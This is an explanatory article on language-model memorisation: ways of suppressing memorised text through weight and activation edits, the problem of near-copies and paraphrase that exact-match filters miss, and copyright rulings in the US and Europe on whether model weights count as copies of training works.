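| Method | Recoverable by greedy decoding | Recoverable in 21 outputs | Correct predictions of the same tokens lost elsewhere | Rise in perplexity after 100 edited passages |
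|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 updates per passage | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% | 52.9 |
| Up to 20 updates per passage | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 255.2 |
| REVS | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% | 2.1 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The unedited model scored 16.6. With up to five updates per passage, perplexity rose by only 1.3 after 50 passages, but the damage grew sharply after that and depended heavily on the order of the edits. The advantage over REVS did not hold on three other models, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

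REVS did better than the five-update method when judged by greedy decoding alone, but worse when judged by all 21 outputs. More attempts could uncover more passages. If each random sample had a 1% chance of producing a passage, 21 samples would miss it about 81% of the time. Hakimi and colleagues therefore do not claim that their edits remove the underlying information. The method also requires the developer to know the passage in advance.

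### Editing activations during generation

A program can also correct the model's internal state as it generates text, leaving the weights unchanged. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same passages. If the model has memorised Alice's phone number, both models may predict the word "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only the model that memorised it gives the right digits a high probability. Zhang and colleagues use such differences to find a direction u that indicates likely memorisation and a direction v that reduces it.

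During generation, the program measures how far the internal state h points along u. If |u·h| is above a threshold, it replaces h with

$$h-\beta\,(u\cdot h)\,v$$

where β sets the strength of the correction. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged, which limits the damage to ordinary text.

In Pythia 6.9B, the correction reduced the share of test sequences that greedy decoding reproduced exactly from 89.3% to 7.0%. It also made the model considerably worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. Heavily repeated text was harder to suppress. When Qwen2.5-7B had trained on three copies of personal records, the correction reduced reproduction from 77% to 1%, but a measure of the model's usefulness fell from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the model still reproduced 84% of the records.

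The correction depends on directions estimated from a sample of passages, so a passage that does not trigger the threshold gets no correction. The memorised text also remains in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the correction.

Alignment training, which teaches chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, has a similar weakness. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can bring back recall that alignment had suppressed.

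## Close copies, paraphrase and the law

A generator can pass a novelty test that checks only for exact copies by changing one detail of a training example. In copyright cases, courts instead ask whether someone took protected expression from a work, so a version with a few words changed, or even a full translation, can still infringe.

### One extra carbon atom

In 2019, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues showed how easily a program that proposes new molecules can pass as original. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters. Ethanol is CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom and leaves out the hydrogen. The AddCarbon program picks a training molecule at random and inserts a C at a random place in its string. It outputs the result if it is a valid molecule not in the training data. From ethanol it could make propanol (CCCO) or ethyl methyl ether (CCOC).

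AddCarbon has learned nothing about chemistry but scored well on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark for molecule generators. The table shows some of the scores Heidenreich reports in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*. They range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column compares the statistics of generated molecules with those of real ones.

| Generator | Valid | Novel | Similar statistics |
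|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies of training molecules | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.929 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| VAE (a neural network) | 0.870 | 0.974 | 0.863 |

AddCarbon beat four of the benchmark's five other generators on the last measure, not counting random copying. Renz and colleagues attribute its success to a permissive novelty score, which counts any molecule as new unless it is exactly in the training data. The statistical score does not reveal the near-copying either, because adding one atom to real molecules barely changes their statistics.

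Renz and colleagues also recommend checking how much probability a model gives to real molecules held out of its training data. AddCarbon would fail this check, because it gives probability zero to any molecule that is not one carbon away from a training molecule. But a generator could pass if it used AddCarbon for only half its outputs and an excellent model for the rest. Each held-out molecule would keep at least half the probability that the excellent model gives it, so the average log-probability would fall by at most one bit. To detect this kind of copying, a developer also has to measure how far each output is from the nearest training example.

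How different an output must be from the training data depends on the purpose. A chemist may care a great deal about one carbon atom, because removing one from ethanol gives methanol, which is poisonous. In a contract, adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a clause.

### Paraphrase, plots and characters

A paraphrase can keep the content of a passage while changing almost all of its wording. "Debt ruined thousands of newcomers who drove the city's famous taxis" restates part of the *New York Times* investigation, but the longest run of words it shares with the newspaper's sentence is "thousands of". A filter that blocks ten-token matches would miss it, and its edit distance from the original is about as large as that of an unrelated sentence.

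Measuring non-literal copying requires a judgement about meaning. The benchmark *CopyBench* (2024) had language models write stories from the openings of published fiction, then checked whether the stories contained events and characters from the originals. The rate of non-literal copying was 2.3% for Llama 3 8B and 6.9% for Llama 3 70B. In a separate test of copied wording, the rates were 0.2% and 10.5%. The tasks differ, so the two sets of rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a small model can copy a story's content while hardly ever copying its text.

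Lemley and Cooper describe a similar case. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had used for training, and varied the length of the prompt. No prompt produced a near-verbatim copy, but one continuation named the narrator as James Stark and gave his nickname, Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. The model had learned something about the character, perhaps from the novel or from reviews of it, and a search for matching passages would not reveal this.

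Models can also reproduce personal facts in different words. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. The questions about each fact used both the title of the subject's page and other names for the same subject. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. For the footballer José García Castro, it wrongly answered "baseball" under his full name but correctly answered "soccer" under his nickname, Pepillo II. Changes in spelling or punctuation made less difference than nicknames and initials.

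Nishida and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy when asked about a subject by one name depended partly on how often the subject appeared under all its names. Someone checking whether a model reveals a private person's address therefore cannot rely on one name or one form of question. The experiment covered public facts, so it did not measure how often models reveal private ones.

A guarantee can cover restated facts if it bounds the probability of every output that reveals them. Differential privacy does this for a fact that occurs in only one training example, but an exact-match filter does not, because it misses paraphrases. This matters more for privacy than for copyright, because data-protection law covers personal information in any wording, while copyright does not protect facts.

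### Access, independent creation and substantial similarity

Copyright forbids copying, and a resemblance between two works is only evidence that copying occurred. In the United States, an author who sues must show that the defendant copied from the work and took enough of its protected expression. Direct proof of copying is rare, so courts often infer it from similarities together with access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see the work. A defendant who created the second work independently has not infringed, even if the two are identical.

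A complete record of a model's training data would largely settle the question of access. But access is a yes-or-no matter, while differential privacy and near access-freeness limit how much access can change a model's outputs. Suppose a page of a novel occurs in only one training example of a differentially private model with ε = 2. The developer had access to the page, but the probability that the model copies it is at most 7.4 times what it would have been without that example, plus δ.

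Such a limit makes copies rare, but it is a weak defence once one has appeared. If a model trained without the page would produce it with probability 10⁻²¹, coincidence is not a believable explanation for a word-for-word match. Much more likely, the page occurred in several training examples or the user supplied it.

Drawing a random index is the closest mathematical counterpart to independent creation. If a program draws from a list of valid outputs without consulting the training examples, and the result happens to match a training example, that example did not cause the match. Such a coincidence is a failure under the bound n/N, although it generally would not infringe copyright. The origin of the list also matters, because a random draw is no defence if every entry contains the same page of a novel followed by a different number.

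Unlike independent creation, exact-match filtering relies on the protected works, because it checks every output against them. A writer who copied a novel and changed every tenth word would not be creating independently, but the result could pass a filter that blocks ten-word matches.

Substantial similarity is the hardest of the three ideas to express mathematically. American courts use several tests for it, and none has a numerical threshold. As Lemley and Cooper explain, the federal appeals court for the western states combines an objective comparison of the two works with the response of an ordinary observer. In a case about songs, the federal appeals court for New York asked whether the defendant took too much of "what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners".

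Near access-freeness and Cohen's definition leave this decision to the law and bound the probability of whatever set of outputs a court would choose. But the same guarantee is less useful for a larger set, so it can limit copied wording much more tightly than copied characters. A model that has never seen a certain novel will practically never write one of its pages, but it might produce a similar character fairly often. If it did so in 1% of its stories, a bound with a factor of 7.4 would allow a model trained on the novel to do so in up to 7.4% of its own.

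### When matching words are lawful and different words are not

Many matches are lawful because nobody owns the shared words or because the author of the training document did not write them. Lemley and Cooper give the example of the copyright notice at the front of a book. Models often memorise it even when they memorise nothing else from the book, because publishers print nearly the same notice in thousands of other books. Reproducing the notice does not infringe the author's copyright, and neither does repeating a bare fact or a line that the author quoted from someone else.

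Copying a small amount of protected text can also be too trivial to infringe, or *de minimis*. Courts consider how noticeable the copied material is as well as how much was copied. A film that briefly showed a whole pinball machine in the background did not infringe the copyright in the machine's artwork. Other short quotations may be fair use, a broad American defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

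None of this gives developers a number of words that is always safe to copy. Copying even a small part of a work can infringe if the part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. For example, a filter that blocks only matches of 50 tokens or more would let through a complete haiku.

Text with no matching words can also infringe. American copyright law gives authors control over derivative works, including translations, abridgments and dramatisations. A French translation of an English novel may share almost no words with the original, so the edit count between them would be about as high as between two unrelated books.

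*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a case about a computer game, is similar to the AddCarbon example. A company sold new levels that users had made for an existing game. The files contained none of the game's pictures, only instructions for which of them to show and where. The combinations were new, but the court held that the files infringed because they produced new scenes from protected material.

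Courts have applied the same reasoning to chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss authors' claims that some of ChatGPT's outputs were substantially similar to their books. One of these outputs was a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The ruling did not decide whether the summary infringed.

A plaintiff has to point to outputs that resemble the protected expression in a particular work. Lemley and Cooper cite two rulings that rejected the claim that every output of a trained model is derivative: *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024 and *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case about generated music, in May 2026.

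### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

A model's weights may encode a passage even if a filter prevents users from ever receiving a copy. If that makes the weights a legal copy, the developer made one by training the model and makes another whenever someone downloads it, whether or not anyone prompts for the text. Guarantees about outputs do not address this, and a near access-free system can even contain a component model that has memorised an entire book. Differential privacy is more relevant because it limits what the weights can depend on.

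Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under American copyright law. They reason that the memorised material must be in the model because the user's prompt did not supply it, and that regurgitation is only a symptom of this. They take no position on whether such copies infringe. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office likewise treated anything in the weights as a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no cases in support.

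Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a narrower, functional view, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The article discloses this and says that, as of July 2026, he was not working for any clients.

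Their argument starts from the statute, which defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. The format does not matter. A film stored as ones and zeros is a copy, and so, in their view, is a book stored in weights that reliably reproduce it. On this basis they sort works into three groups:

1. Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short prompt, with the same result each time. A court would probably find a copy in the model.
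2. Thousands of attempts fail to produce any significant part of *Sandman Slim*. Unless a better method recovers the text, there is no copy in any meaningful legal sense.
3. Some works appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, among many different outputs. Here the model probably holds only the ingredients of a copy, and generation creates the copy itself.

For the third group, Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a decision tree. If one attempt in 1,000 produces the book, nobody would say that the other 999 outputs were already stored in the model, so it would be odd to say that the infringing one was. They also mention Microsoft Word, which can produce every *Harry Potter* book but contains none of them, because the user would have to type every word.

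The comparison with Word is weak for memorised text because the model itself supplies the words. Lemley and Cooper also acknowledge a difficulty with the decision tree. The memorised passage might have a probability of one in 1,000 and each alternative one in 100 million, making the passage 100,000 times as likely as any alternative. That difference comes from training on the passage, so the passage is in the model in a way that the alternatives are not.

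Cooper co-wrote both articles, and they largely agree about the technology. However, Cooper and Grimmelmann require a passage to be probable enough to rule out coincidence, whereas the functional view requires it to be probable enough that someone could practically extract it. The difference is large for *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised more than two thirds of the book but will reliably reproduce only about an eighth of it word for word, even in 100,000 attempts.

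The functional test also makes a model's legal status depend on the search methods other people have developed. Lemley and Cooper note that a deterministic search can often recover a passage that random sampling produces only once in 1,000 attempts. Publishing a better search method could therefore make unchanged weights count as a copy. They accept that the answer may change as methods improve, and call their conclusion tentative.

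A developer might not be liable even if a court finds a copy in the model's weights. Lemley and Cooper suggest two defences, and guardrails on outputs could help with both. If the guardrails make the text practically impossible to extract, a court might treat the copy as *de minimis*, though this would extend the doctrine. The copy might also be fair use if it only influences how the model writes other things. Neither defence would help much with openly released weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the guardrails. The developer of an open model could also face larger damages, because each download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for that difference.

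### Rulings in Europe

The Munich Regional Court gave the clearest ruling that a model's weights can be a copy on 11 November 2025, in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, the German society that manages music rights. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the disputed song lyrics. It held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law, and that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers also infringed copyright.

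OpenAI relied on a European exception that allows copying for text and data mining. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the court rejected this defence because the exception covers preparatory copying to extract information, but training had transferred the lyrics themselves into the model. The court also held that rights holders had not consented to memorisation, since OpenAI itself described it as a rare error.

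The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs, both in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI also had to disclose its related revenue and compensate GEMA. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences or retraining. A filter would affect only the outputs, so it could not by itself satisfy the part of the order that concerns the model.

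A guest post, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that a model's ability to reproduce a work does not show that the model stores it in a legally relevant sense. The post cites the estimate by Morris and colleagues of 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives a billion-parameter model room for about 450 megabytes, far too little to store all its training data. But the court had to decide about only nine lyrics. At 2,000 characters each, they would take up about 18 kilobytes, or 1/25,000 of that capacity.

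The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court and could lead to a referral to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the picture agency's photographs, and noted that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images. Getty dropped its claim about outputs during the trial, so the court did not rule on it. Lemley and Cooper point out that the two courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence. Even so, the two courts' reasoning is hard to reconcile, since weights do not directly store the letters of a song's lyrics either. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's challenge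 in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Hungarian publisher Like Company's case against Google is the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Szpunar gave the court his non-binding advice on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He addresses them anyway, sometimes only provisionally, and concludes that training involves reproducing protected works.

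He considers the relevant questions to be about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web when a user asks about the news. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, summarises the advice that a chatbot can infringe by giving answers that let readers skip the article, or by getting past a paywall. Facts remain free to use. A developer could satisfy every guarantee about training data and still infringe in these ways, because the retrieved text does not come from the model's weights.

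### Rulings in the United States

When Lemley and Cooper wrote, more than 100 lawsuits over generative AI were pending, but American courts had not yet decided whether a model is a copy. Courts have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful derivative work simply because it learned from protected works. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that claim "nonsensical" in 2023.

Two rulings from June 2025 held that training language models on books was fair use, but both left open a different result if the models had reproduced the books for users. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their works. But the authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and Anthropic filtered its outputs. The judge wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.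 A guarantee about outputs would therefore have been relevant to this ruling, even though it does not address copies retained in the weights.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, prompts designed to extract text produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The judge ruled for Meta but stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. The finding about extraction applies only to the plaintiffs' books. Lemley and Cooper also could not extract one of them, Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, from Llama 3.1 70B, but the same model generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word when they gave it only the novel's first sentence.

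In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair use defence in 2025, mainly because Ross was building a competing legal research service. Ross's system was not a generative model, so the ruling has little bearing on memorised text.

### The EU code of practice

Under the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers who sign the copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation. These commitments apply whether a developer uses the model in its own products or supplies it to other companies.

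The code does not require a particular method or set a maximum rate of copying. The safeguards could include a filter, deduplication or differentially private training. The code uses the legal standard of infringement rather than a count of matching words, so a developer who blocks only exact matches may not have met the commitment.
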